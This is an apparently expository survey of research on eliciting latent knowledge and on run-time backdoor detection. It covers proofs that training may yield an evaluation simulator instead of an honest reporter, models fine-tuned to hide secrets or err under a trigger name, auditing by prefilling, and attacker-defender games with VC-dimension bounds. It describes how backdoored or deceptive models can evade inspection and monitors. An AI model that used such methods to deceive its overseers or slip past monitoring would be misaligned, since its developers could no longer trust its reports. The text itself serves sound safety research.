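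Tests that take little effort are most valuable when the result is clear. The human simulator shows that correct answers on easy cases cannot by themselves guarantee honest answers on hard ones, and no experiment on a particular network could remove that possibility. TurnTrout's complaint is stronger against the later counterexamples, because researchers could try to measure whether translation takes more computation than simulation in real models. If they found that translation took far less, and that the gap grew as models improved, a breaker could still describe a world in which the trend reversed, but it would be odd for a developer to give that story the same weight as the measurements.

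### What readers took from the report

Readers who reviewed the report about a year later, on the forum where ARC had announced it, mostly praised it as a way to learn. One contest entrant wrote that they had benefited most from seeing the builder-breaker method in action, and that working through the failures had made it clearer how difficult alignment is. ELK was a main topic of conversation among junior researchers in Berkeley in early 2022, with weekend retreats devoted to it. The same reviewer guessed that at least a hundred people had engaged with the problem, and quite possibly more than five hundred.

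That reviewer was not persuaded by the focus on the worst case and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the chance of disaster. Many people had also been unsure what a solution to ELK would be for, or whether it would solve all of alignment. Another reviewer praised the report for connecting toy examples to philosophical problems, and said that ELK was still unsolved as far as they knew. A third had given up after a few pages but thought the report was an excellent model of how to present a problem.

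These opinions come from a few people who were already interested in alignment, but they agree with the contest results. Outsiders could learn the game quickly and play it well enough to win money. Nobody mentions a theorem, or a result that others later used. Other researchers did take up the problem itself. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which introduces the research group's own work on the subject, credits ARC's report with identifying the problem and then turns to what researchers can find inside actual trained models. ARC had hoped to see significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Explaining why it is hard would first require defining what it means for a model to know something, which the builder-breaker game had deliberately left to judgement.

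## Attempts to state the latent knowledge problem formally

Proving anything about eliciting latent knowledge requires first defining what it means for a system to believe something, which answers count as honest, and what the developers can see and use in training. The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues is fairly precise only about the last.

An appendix to that report starts from an ordinary machine-learning system, with an architecture, a loss function that measures its errors and an algorithm that reduces the loss. A solution must supply a modified system that also answers questions in natural language and is still competitive with the original. Anyone could check these requirements. The modified system must also never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. The appendix only lists signs of such knowledge, such as a feature of the system's computation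 that tracks the fact in question and helps the system at its original task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a system could show all the signs and still not really know.

### A version in the Game of Life

The same report does define honesty exactly in one small world, whose entire physics is the Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to three fixed rules. The people there cannot see individual cells, only the number of live cells in large blocks, so they think in terms of objects. One of these, type D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. Each type is an exact pattern of cells, but the people do not know this.

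The predictor assigns a probability to every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the observations so far, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose somebody asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of the histories that have D's pattern there at that time. The human simulator works out what counts people would see and draws the conclusions people would draw from them. Christiano and colleagues write out both as short programs.

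This lets them restate the breaker's argument against a complexity penalty in terms of program length. The translator has to store each object's pattern cell by cell, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern's size. They assume that people's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. If so, the simulator is the shorter program once the objects are large enough.

The definition of honesty works here because the predictor's beliefs are an explicit list of histories with probabilities, but a trained network contains no such list.

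### Belief and honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) wanted definitions that would apply to a much wider range of agents. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node, one for an agent's decisions and one for the utility it receives. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent sees that variable before it decides.

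In the main example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody measures it directly. It is therefore latent for the developers, and the reward they give for answers cannot depend on it.

One diagram, M\*, represents the real world, and another, M^A, represents the agent's beliefs. They have the same variables but may have different arrows and probabilities. If someone asks the agent for the value of Y, the truthful answer is the actual value, and the honest answer is the most probable value in M^A given what the agent observes. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and calls a player offside is honest but not truthful.

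In this formalism, an agent is a rule that supplies a policy for every change in the distribution of the variables. It is *robustly capable* if that policy is always the best available. Suppose an agent's reward depends on the real wind, and the agent learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A robustly capable agent will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

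The developers cannot reward honesty directly, because they do not see M^A. They can sometimes reward true answers, and Friedl and colleagues prove that for some agents this is equivalent to rewarding honesty. Their proof uses a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Roughly, if an agent's expected utility is less than δ below the maximum under every change of distribution, then its probabilities differ from the real ones by at most Cδ, for some constant C. Suppose that the agent's observations determine Y, so that the true value has probability 1 in M\*. The agent then gives that value a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is below 1/2, the agent's best guess is always right, so honest answers and true answers are the same.

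The result holds for almost all diagrams with one decision, provided the best policy depends on the distribution and the answer influences nothing except the reward. The second condition is more likely to hold for a weather reporter than for a system whose answers help decide which plan it carries out.

The definition also ties belief closely to the truth when an agent is nearly optimal, because M^A is then nearly a copy of M\*. For a weaker agent, the formalism assumes that some M^A exists but gives no way to find it in an actual network.

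### Two agents with the same training record

Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns a starting agent and the data into a new agent. They add to the diagram an evaluator that makes its best guess at the right answer from what it can see. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise.

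One of their examples is an AI that judges whether code is correct. In a minimal version, a program can have an obvious bug, a subtle bug or neither. The evaluator notices only obvious bugs, while both agents notice both kinds. No program used in training has a subtle bug.

| Program | Evaluator | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training: no bug | Correct | Correct | Correct |
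| Training: obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| In use: subtle bug only | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The **evaluation simulator** gives whatever answer the evaluator would give. It generalizes the human simulator to evaluators that need not be human. Both agents get perfect scores in training, and the developers cannot distinguish them by varying the share of programs with obvious bugs from 0 to 100%.

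The general proof follows the same course.

1. In training the evaluator is always right, so a reward for true answers and a reward for matching the evaluator have the same optimal policies.
2. Take an agent that is optimal at matching the evaluator under every distribution, including those outside training. In training it is also optimal at giving true answers.
3. If the strategy is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training, it may produce this one.
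4. By assumption, there is some distribution outside training on which the evaluator makes mistakes. There the agent knows the right answer and gives the evaluator's wrong one.

This is the impossibility theorem. Perfect feedback during training does not help if the evaluator can go wrong anywhere else.

The result is worse with imperfect feedback. Suppose 1% of the training programs have only a subtle bug, and the evaluator passes all of these. The honest agent now scores 99% and the simulator 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the agent can predict the evaluator's mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes that the agent cannot predict need not have this effect, because the true answer can still be its best guess at the evaluator's verdict.

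### How much the theorem excludes

The proof depends mainly on the definition of "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may produce either of them. Once the simulator's perfect training record is established, the conclusion does little more than restate this definition. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the two reporters have identical loss if the labels contain no mistakes. The theorem extends that observation beyond the vault example and drops the assumption that people reason with Bayes nets. It also identifies the assumption that a successful strategy has to violate.

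All the penalties that the builder tried in 2021 were attempts to break the theorem's assumption, so the theorem does not apply to them. It also does not obviously apply to ordinary gradient descent, which may consistently tend to find one kind of agent. Nobody knows which kind, and the phrase "for all the developers know" covers that ignorance. The theorem therefore depends partly on what developers can currently show, and it could stop applying to a strategy even if the strategy stays the same.

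The paper's abstract omits indifference and states that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Read literally, this is too strong. In the code example, an algorithm could choose, from all the agents with perfect scores, the one that passes the fewest programs. This algorithm depends only on behaviour and always picks the honest agent.

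The developers would have been lucky, because if the apparent bug were really a harmless quirk of style, the training data would look exactly the same, and the same algorithm would produce an agent that rejects good code. This suggests a better argument for the abstract's claim that does not mention indifference. If two worlds give the same data and the same starting agent, a deterministic algorithm produces the same agent in both, and that agent must be wrong in one of them.

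But this argument works only if the starting agent is the same in both worlds, which it would not be in the latent knowledge problem. A model trained on a lot of code may already know whether the quirk is harmless, and training based only on its answers could still build on that knowledge. So the stronger argument fails in the case people care about, and the theorem as proved requires indifference to cover that case.

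The theorem rules out only strategies that avoid the simulator "with certainty". It gives no probability that training produces the simulator, so it would apply to a strategy that failed once in a trillion runs as well as to one that failed every time. By that standard, no public-key encryption scheme is secure either, since an attacker might guess the secret key. Cryptographers instead require only that the adversary's advantage be negligible. An equivalent requirement here would need a probability distribution over the agents that training can produce, which the formalism lacks.

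The theorem also does not cover methods that read a model's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability as future work. But reading internals is not enough by itself. Developers could train probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input, on questions they can answer. One probe might detect the network's representation of the truth, while another detects its representation of what the evaluator will think. If the two agree on every training question, the developers face the same choice as before, now between probes, and need some further reason to prefer one. The breaker used the obfuscated simulator in 2021 to warn that inspecting the network's workings may not provide that reason.

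The formalism omits parts of the original problem. The agent and the developers share one set of variables, and every question names one of them, so nothing corresponds to the mismatch between cells and objects in the Game of Life. Agents also make perfect use of their models, which removes the arguments about how much computation translation takes. These simplifications strengthen an impossibility result, because the difficulty remains even when the problem is made easier. But they seriously weaken the formalism as a definition of the problem, since a strategy could succeed in this setting and still fail whenever the system's concepts differ from ours.

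Even so, unlike the builder-breaker game, the definitions let anyone propose a strategy and work out whether it is indifferent, or drop an assumption and see which proof fails. Friedl and colleagues name several assumptions that others could relax, beginning with the shared variables.

### Quirky language models

Experimenters can't establish how a method performs in the worst case, because they can only test the models they have. They also have to build situations in which they know the right answers and withhold those answers from the method under test.

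In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and fine-tuned eight base models on each, which gave 96 quirky models. The largest had 12 billion parameters.

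In the main test, the researchers train a linear probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts, then apply it to the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts, where the model's own answers are unreliable. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

On average, a probe that learns Bob's labels in his own contexts scores 0.53 against the truth, and one that learns the correct labels in Alice's contexts scores 0.87. The best method, a logistic regression on pairs of prompts that differ only in the attached answer, scored 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap. The paper reports that 89% is recovered when the probe moves from truthful to untruthful contexts without the added difficulty. Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that flags Bob's hard questions with a score of 0.95.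 This is an early example of the kind of detection ARC is pursuing in its work on heuristic explanation.

This is a small-scale example of the ambiguity in the impossibility theorem. In Alice's contexts the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn either. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random probes, flipped the sign of any that did worse than chance on Alice's easy questions, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Probes that matched the truth and probes that matched Bob's answers were both fairly common.

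In practice, probes on the middle layers usually kept following the truth in Bob's contexts, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to copying his answers. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe gets at least 95% of the way from chance to its best score on the training distribution. This rule gives a reason to prefer some probes over others that fit the training data equally well, as the theorem requires of a successful strategy. However, the rule depends on a regularity in these models, and the researchers proposed it partly because of what they saw in the same experiments.

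The averages also include some poor results. On a set of science questions, no method recovered even half of the gap. On two other sets, fine-tuning had barely taught the models Bob's errors, so the gap was too small for a meaningful measure of recovery. Recovery by Contrast Consistent Search, which looks for a direction in the activations that gives consistent results for a statement and its negation, fell from 54% to 15% when it was trained on all the questions, including those that nobody could label. The method needs almost no labels, so it should have benefited from the extra questions. In one model, varying the wording of the prompts cut its recovery from 67% to about zero but barely reduced that of the best supervised method.

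Two features of the design probably make the test easier than the real problem. Fine-tuning taught each model to answer correctly whenever Alice was present, which may have made the truth unusually easy for a probe to find. Also, nobody trained the models to hide anything from a probe. Bob makes mistakes by a simple rule, whereas the breaker in the 2021 game could choose the hardest system to handle that was still consistent with the story.

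Earlier in 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues had taken an approach closer to the vault. Their models learned to predict several measurements of an outcome, and the methods under test had to infer the outcome itself after training only on cases where the measurements were accurate. Mallen and colleagues thought this setup was less like supervising a capable model, because the models never learned the truth from correct labels. For the same reason, it may be a fairer test of whether a method can find knowledge that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

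### Models that keep secrets

Later experiments trained models to conceal information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the descriptions it was trained on. Methods that used only the model's outputs and methods that read its internals both recovered the word.

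A few months later, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A second language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various tools. The most effective tools in every setting used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

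Prefilling requires no access to the model's internals, so auditors could extract these secrets from behaviour alone. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns what training is certain to produce, not whether an auditor can catch a particular model. Because prefilling is so simple, its success suggests that the models had learned little more than to deny their secret when asked directly. It might not work on a model under pressure to deceive its auditors. Cywiński and colleagues released the models and code, so other researchers can test new methods on the same secrets or train models that are harder to question.

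Methods published in 2026 try to extract more knowledge from a model's internals. *MechELK* (2026) finds activations that seem to carry the relevant knowledge, intervenes on them to check that the link is causal, and then alters them to bring the knowledge out. The check resembles one of the signs of knowledge in the 2021 appendix, which required a feature to help cause the system's success. The paper reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. A wrong answer may simply be a mistake, so interpreting that figure also requires knowing how often the method "finds" knowledge that a model lacks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model that can access the model's internal states and report on them.

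These experiments have given researchers scores to improve on, which the builder-breaker game did not. But a score of 75% or 78.3% is an average over cases that somebody chose, and it does not bound how badly the method could do against a model outside the test.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the choice between translator and simulator. During training, the model learns to respond to evaluators of varying quality and is told how good each one is. After training, the developers ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. They hope that a model that has seen how answers change as oversight improves will continue the pattern to the truth. The reasoning of Friedl and colleagues implies that two models could respond identically to every evaluator in training and still disagree about the ideal one, with the first reporting what it knows and the second reporting what a somewhat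 better evaluator would have believed. An experiment could measure how often each kind of model appears, as long as it included questions that even the best evaluator used in training cannot answer correctly.

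## A formal game for recognising backdoors at run time

Much of the difficulty in formalising the latent knowledge problem comes from defining what a model knows. We get a simpler problem if we ignore knowledge and consider only a pattern of behaviour: two systems agree on almost every input and differ on a rare one. A backdoor is a deliberate modification of a model that produces this pattern. For example, a bank employee might alter the model that screens loan applications so that it approves one application it used to refuse and treats nearly all others as before. That application is the **backdoor trigger**, an input on which the modified model's output differs from the original's.

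*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a security game in which a defender tries to recognise a backdoor's trigger when it arrives. A shorter version with the same title (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) appeared at ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference. ARC's interest in backdoors came from an analogy with deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to behave differently later, but the game does not depend on that analogy. The attacker can rewrite the model in any way, whereas in most earlier theory it planted the backdoor by corrupting training data.

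### The moves

The game uses a class F of functions that take an n-bit string and return 0 or 1. F might contain every neural network of a certain size, or every decision tree. Real models give longer outputs, but ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests reading them one bit at a time.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
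2. The challenger draws the trigger x\* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. This function is *valid* if f\*(x\*) differs from f(x\*) and the two functions disagree on a random input from D with probability at most ε.
4. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives the defender f and a fresh random input x. On tails, it gives the defender f\* and x\*.
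5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins if it accepts on heads or rejects on tails. It also wins on tails if f\* was not valid.

The defender receives a complete description of the function, so it can run the function on any input or study how it works. It can also draw any number of random inputs from D. It isn't given the original function for comparison or told how the coin landed.

The class F is **ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ** if some detection method A wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. In symbols, there is an A such that for all D and all f in F,

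E over x\* ∼ D of [ min over f\* ∈ F of Pr(A wins) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

For every distribution and every original function, A must win with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over triggers, even if the attacker chooses the backdoored function that is worst for A for each trigger.

The symbols appear in the same order as the moves. A comes first, so the attacker can exploit every detail of it. The original function f is outside the average over triggers because the attacker chooses it before seeing x\*, and f\* is inside because the attacker chooses it afterwards. The formula replaces the attacker with "for all" and "min", so the attacker has unlimited computing power and is constrained only by ε and the random trigger.

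The roles are reversed from the encryption game, because here the attacker wants the two cases to look the same. A defender can win half the time by guessing, so a confidence of 98.5% is an advantage of 0.485, which the defender wants to maximise.

Whether f\* is valid depends only on the total probability of the inputs on which it differs from f, so nobody has to judge what the model knows or whether a story is plausible, as the referee in the builder-breaker game does.

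### Why the defender waits for an input

The game asks the defender to recognise backdoors at run time, rather than by inspecting the model before anyone uses it, because inspection can fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model alone will reveal.

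A defender at run time has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether the current input is the trigger, rather than search for the trigger among 2^n possible inputs. In the bank example, a monitor would check each application before anyone acted on the model's decision. Since the functions return only 0 or 1, a monitor that recognises a trigger can also recover the original answer by flipping the output. Christiano and colleagues compare this to giving the defender one more chance to modify the model after the attacker has finished, which is enough protection if the attacker gets only one opportunity.

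In practice the monitor would nearly always be handling a case that never occurs in the game, a backdoored function with an ordinary input. The definition covers this case indirectly. A winning method has to work for every original function in F, and the backdoored function f\* is also in F, so the attacker could have chosen it as the original. If the method loses at most a fraction δ of games, it rejects a random input with probability at most 2δ for any function in F, including f\*.

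### Why the trigger is random and comes late

The least natural rule in the game requires the attacker to have a strategy that works for whatever trigger turns up. This is reasonable for the bank employee if someone else's circumstances determine the application, but many attackers could choose a trigger that suits them. ARC presents the rule as a simple substitute for a more realistic restriction that would be hard to formalise. Without some restriction, the original and backdoored functions are interchangeable, so defence is impossible.

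Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a class F of password checkers, each of which returns 1 on a single ten-bit string, its password, and 0 on the other 1,023 strings. Let D be uniform over all 1,024 strings. Two different checkers disagree only on their two passwords, so the attacker may replace any checker with any other as long as ε is at least 2/1,024, or about 0.2%.

Suppose we change the rules so that the attacker sees the trigger x\* before it chooses either function. It makes x\* the password of f and gives f\* another password at random. Since f returns 1 on x\* and f\* returns 0, the backdoor is valid. (If the random password happens to be x\*, the attacker keeps f\* and gives f a different one.) On both heads and tails, the defender sees a checker with a random password and an unrelated random input, so no defender can win more than half the time, however much it computes.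 In effect the attacker has removed a backdoor instead of inserting one, because the original function was the one that behaved unusually on x\*.

Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to f before the challenger draws the trigger x\*. Let a be the password of f. The trigger is almost never a, so f returns 0 on it, and the attacker needs a checker that returns 1. The only such checker is the one whose password is x\*. On tails, the defender therefore almost always receives a checker and its password, but on heads the trigger matches the checker's password in only one in 1,024 games. A defender that rejects whenever the checker returns 1 on the trigger wins with probability 1,023/1,024.

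An attacker that could choose its own trigger would do as well as under the changed rules, since it could draw x\* at random and then follow the same plan. The definition prevents this by placing the choice of f outside the average over triggers, so the attacker must choose f before x\* is drawn. If the choice were moved inside the average, a defender that nearly always wins would win no more often than by guessing.

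### Measuring how much freedom the attacker has

The password checkers are easy to defend because the class contains so few functions that the attacker has only one way to respond to most triggers. A richer class would give the attacker more options. The **VC dimension**, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this richness. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in the class outputs those values. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

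The password checkers shatter any single input, since some checker returns 1 on it and others return 0. They don't shatter any pair of inputs, because no checker returns 1 on both, so their VC dimension is 1.

Alarms that sound whenever the temperature is between a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2. For readings of 10 and 20 degrees, the limits can be set so that the alarm sounds at neither, only at 10, only at 20, or at both, so these alarms shatter the pair. They cannot shatter any three readings, because an alarm that sounds at the lowest and the highest must also sound at the middle one.

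For neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension at roughly the number of parameters.

Learning theorists use the VC dimension because it determines how many random examples somebody needs in order to learn an unknown function from the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that it also determines whether the defender can win. Write d for the VC dimension of F. With unlimited computing time, the best confidence the defender can achieve is

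max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity between two fixed multiples of dε once d is large. The proof supplies explicit multiples. Some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and for every defender there is an attacker that holds it to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that neither figure drops below 1/2. As the inputs get longer, d and ε may both change, and the confidence tends to 1 exactly when dε tends to 0. In other words, defence succeeds when ε is small compared with 1/d.

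Roughly, this is because if ε is that small, f\* must be an unusual member of the class. It differs from f only on inputs so rare that someone trying to learn f\* from a moderate number of its answers would probably never see one, and would learn something close to f instead.

### Learning the function again and voting

To turn this observation into an algorithm, the defender needs a way of learning. Christiano and colleagues use a predictor from a 1994 result by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Given m − 1 random inputs labelled by an unknown function in F, it guesses the label of one more random input and is wrong with probability at most d/m. This bound holds for every input distribution and every function in F.

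Call the function and input that the defender receives f′ and x′. The defender proceeds as follows.

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs from D and label them by running f′.
2. Give these labelled inputs to the predictor and ask it for the label of x′, without showing it f′(x′).
3. Repeat with fresh random inputs until there are r predictions.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′). Otherwise accept.

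On heads, f′ is the original function and x′ is a random input, so each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m. The vote may not make errors much rarer than this, because x′ stays the same in every round and some inputs may be hard to predict from any sample. The defender can therefore only use Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. The average share of wrong votes is at most d/m, so the share exceeds one half with probability at most 2d/m.

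On tails, the defender wants the votes to equal f(x\*). Since f\*(x\*) is different, the mismatch would expose the backdoor. A vote can go wrong in two ways.

- **The sample contains an input on which f and f\* disagree.** Each input has probability at most ε of being one of these, so the chance for the whole sample is at most (m − 1)ε. The defender takes m just above 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance at or below 1/5. The samples in different rounds are independent, so here voting does help. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, a quarter or more of the votes fail in this way with probability at most e^(−r/200).
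- **The predictor would have been wrong even with labels from f.** This again has probability at most d/m, so by Markov's inequality a quarter or more of the votes fail in this way with probability at most 4d/m.

If fewer than a quarter of the votes fail in each way, most votes are right and the defender rejects. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the total chance of losing is at most 3d/m (the average of 2d/m and 4d/m) plus half of e^(−r/200). The first term is less than 15dε because m is greater than 1/(5ε), and more rounds make the second term as small as the defender likes.

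The bound of 4d/m depends on the trigger being random. The predictor's guarantee covers a random input and a function fixed independently of it, and x\* and f meet both conditions only because the attacker commits to f before the challenger draws x\*. An attacker who could choose x\* freely could pick an input that the predictor always gets wrong, or one unlike anything drawn from D, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

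Suppose d is 100 and ε is 0.00001, so the two functions disagree on at most one input in 100,000. Then m is about 20,000. At most a fifth of the samples contain a disagreement. The term 3d/m is 300/20,000, or 1.5%, and with 2,000 rounds the remaining term adds about 0.002%. The defender wins about 98.5% of games, after running the suspect function about 40 million times.

The samples can be too large or too small. If each contained 200,000 inputs, up to about 86% of the samples would include a disagreement, and the majority might learn the backdoor. If each contained 1,000, hardly any would include one, but the bound on the main error term would rise to 30%.

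The guarantee gets worse quickly as ε grows. The table keeps d at 100 and leaves out the term that more rounds can remove.

| ε | m | Confidence the vote guarantees | Most that any defender can guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 20,001 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 0.0001 | 2,001 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 201 | 50%, by guessing | 95% |
| 0.01 | 21 | 50%, by guessing | 50.5% |

At ε = 0.001, the error bound 3d/m is about 149%, so it gives no information. The vote's guarantee beats guessing only when ε is below about 1/3,000. The theorem does not establish how well a defender could do between that point and about 1/100, where defence becomes impossible in the worst case.

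These numbers are less useful for a working monitor than for a player of the game. Even in the first row, the proof allows the defender to reject up to 1% of ordinary inputs, so a bank that screened a million applications could get 10,000 false alarms for one real trigger. The problem is worse for large models. If a network with a billion parameters has a VC dimension of about a billion, the guarantee is useful only when ε is below one in 30 billion. ARC acknowledges that VC-dimension bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, but points out that learning usually works better in practice than the bounds suggest, and that the defender's method would too because it relies on learning.

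The predictor's exponential running time is a more serious obstacle. What a polynomial-time defender can do is a separate question.

### What the attacker does when ε is larger

The last column of the table comes from an attack that uses a set of d inputs that F shatters. The attacker picks one of these inputs, s, gives each of the other d − 1 inputs probability ε, and gives s the remaining probability. For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, 99 inputs have probability 0.001 each and s has probability 0.901.

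The attacker picks a random pattern of 0s and 1s on the 99 inputs, with 0 on s, and chooses a function in F that produces it as the original function. Such a function exists because F shatters the set. If the trigger is one of the 99, the attacker switches to the function whose pattern differs from the original only at the trigger. The two functions disagree on inputs of total probability exactly ε, so the backdoor is valid.

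A random pattern with one entry flipped is still random. The defender therefore sees the same thing on tails as on heads, a random pattern and an input unrelated to it, and can only guess. In the other 90.1% of games, the trigger is s and the attacker has no valid backdoor, so the defender wins by accepting. The defender's overall chance of winning is at most 0.901 + 0.099/2, or about 95%.

The definition lets the attacker choose f but does not specify whether the choice can be random. This does not affect the result, because if a defender wins 95% of the time on average over patterns, it wins at most 95% of the time against at least one pattern.

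### The debt to data poisoning

The idea of voting comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's game, the attacker knows which test input the learner must label, and may replace a fraction η of the training examples to make the learner mislabel it. The learner splits the n training examples into about 7ηn parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a majority vote.

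With 10,000 examples and η = 0.001, the attacker can replace 10 examples, and the learner splits the data into 70 parts of about 143 examples each. A replaced example affects only the part that contains it, so at least 60 of the 70 classifiers train on clean data. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the error is at most 42ηd when some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly. They also use a shattered set to show that, for some distribution, no learner can get the error below ηd/32, as long as that figure is at most 1/100.

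Christiano and colleagues follow this proof closely but could not just cite the theorem, because nobody tampers with a dataset in the backdoor game. The poisoner has a fixed budget, which strictly limits how many parts of the training set it can spoil. The backdoor attacker is limited only by a probability, so the number of spoiled samples is random, and the proof needs Hoeffding's inequality to bound it. Unlike the learner, which has to divide up a fixed training set, the backdoor defender has the function and can use it to label as many fresh samples as it needs.

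Hanneke and colleagues also considered the poisoning game on data that no function in the class fits perfectly. They showed that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make roughly twice as many errors as the best function in the class, and left open whether a learner that uses randomness could avoid this. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that it can, even if the attacker sees the random bits in advance. Their learner's error exceeds that of the best function by about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do substantially better. This guarantee is much weaker than the earlier one. If dη is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger. The backdoor game avoids the problem by requiring f to belong to F.

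### Sampling a nearby function

The learner that Chornomaz and colleagues use picks a function at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of training examples the function gets wrong. Christiano and colleagues had given the backdoor defender a similar option in place of learning and voting. The defender starts from a prior distribution P over F and draws a single function h from a Boltzmann distribution, with probability proportional to P(h)·e^(−m·|h − f′|), where |h − f′| is the probability that h and the suspect function f′ disagree on a random input. The defender rejects if h(x′) differs from f′(x′).

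A large m keeps h close to the suspect function, and therefore close to f, but if m is too large, the draw depends heavily on whether the defender received f or f\*. Replacing one with the other changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), which is about 7.4 when m is 1/ε. So if functions drawn around f seldom disagree with f on a random input, functions drawn around f\* seldom disagree with f at x\*, even though the attacker chose f\* knowing x\*. With a suitable prior, the chance of losing is at most a constant times dε·log(1/dε). For d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, the logarithm multiplies dε by about 7. Christiano and colleagues show that an analysis of this kind cannot remove the logarithm.

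They nevertheless consider this approach more promising against real backdoors. It needs only one draw, which a defender could approximate by slightly perturbing the suspect network's parameters, without training a new network from scratch. The defender can also check how far to trust the result in the game it is playing by measuring how often functions drawn around the suspect function disagree with that function. When m is 1/ε, the corresponding rate for the original function is at most about 7.4 times the sum of the measured rate and ε.

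## What an efficient defender can and cannot do

Because the predictor behind the vote takes exponential time, Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. A class F is **efficiently defendable** if there is a polynomial p such that, for every positive δ and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detection method runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and wins with probability at least 1 − δ.

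The limit on ε restricts the attacker. Without it, hardly any class would qualify, because when ε is large, the attack on a shattered set beats even a defender with unlimited time. The limit can be strict, say 1/n^10, but the defender must also handle every smaller ε, including values like 2^−n, which may allow the two functions to disagree on only one input.

### Defence by learning

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed the definition of learning now called **probably approximately correct** (PAC) learning. The learner receives an error limit α, a failure limit β, and random inputs from a distribution D, labelled by an unknown function f in the class. It outputs a hypothesis, which need not belong to the class but must be quick to evaluate. With probability at least 1 − β, the hypothesis must be wrong on at most a fraction α of inputs drawn from D. The class is efficiently PAC learnable if one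 algorithm achieves this for every f and every D in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/β.

The temperature alarms from the previous section are an easy case. The learner finds the lowest and highest readings at which the alarm sounded and outputs an alarm with those limits. This new alarm can be wrong only about readings between a true limit and the nearest example that set off the original, and such readings are rare with enough examples.

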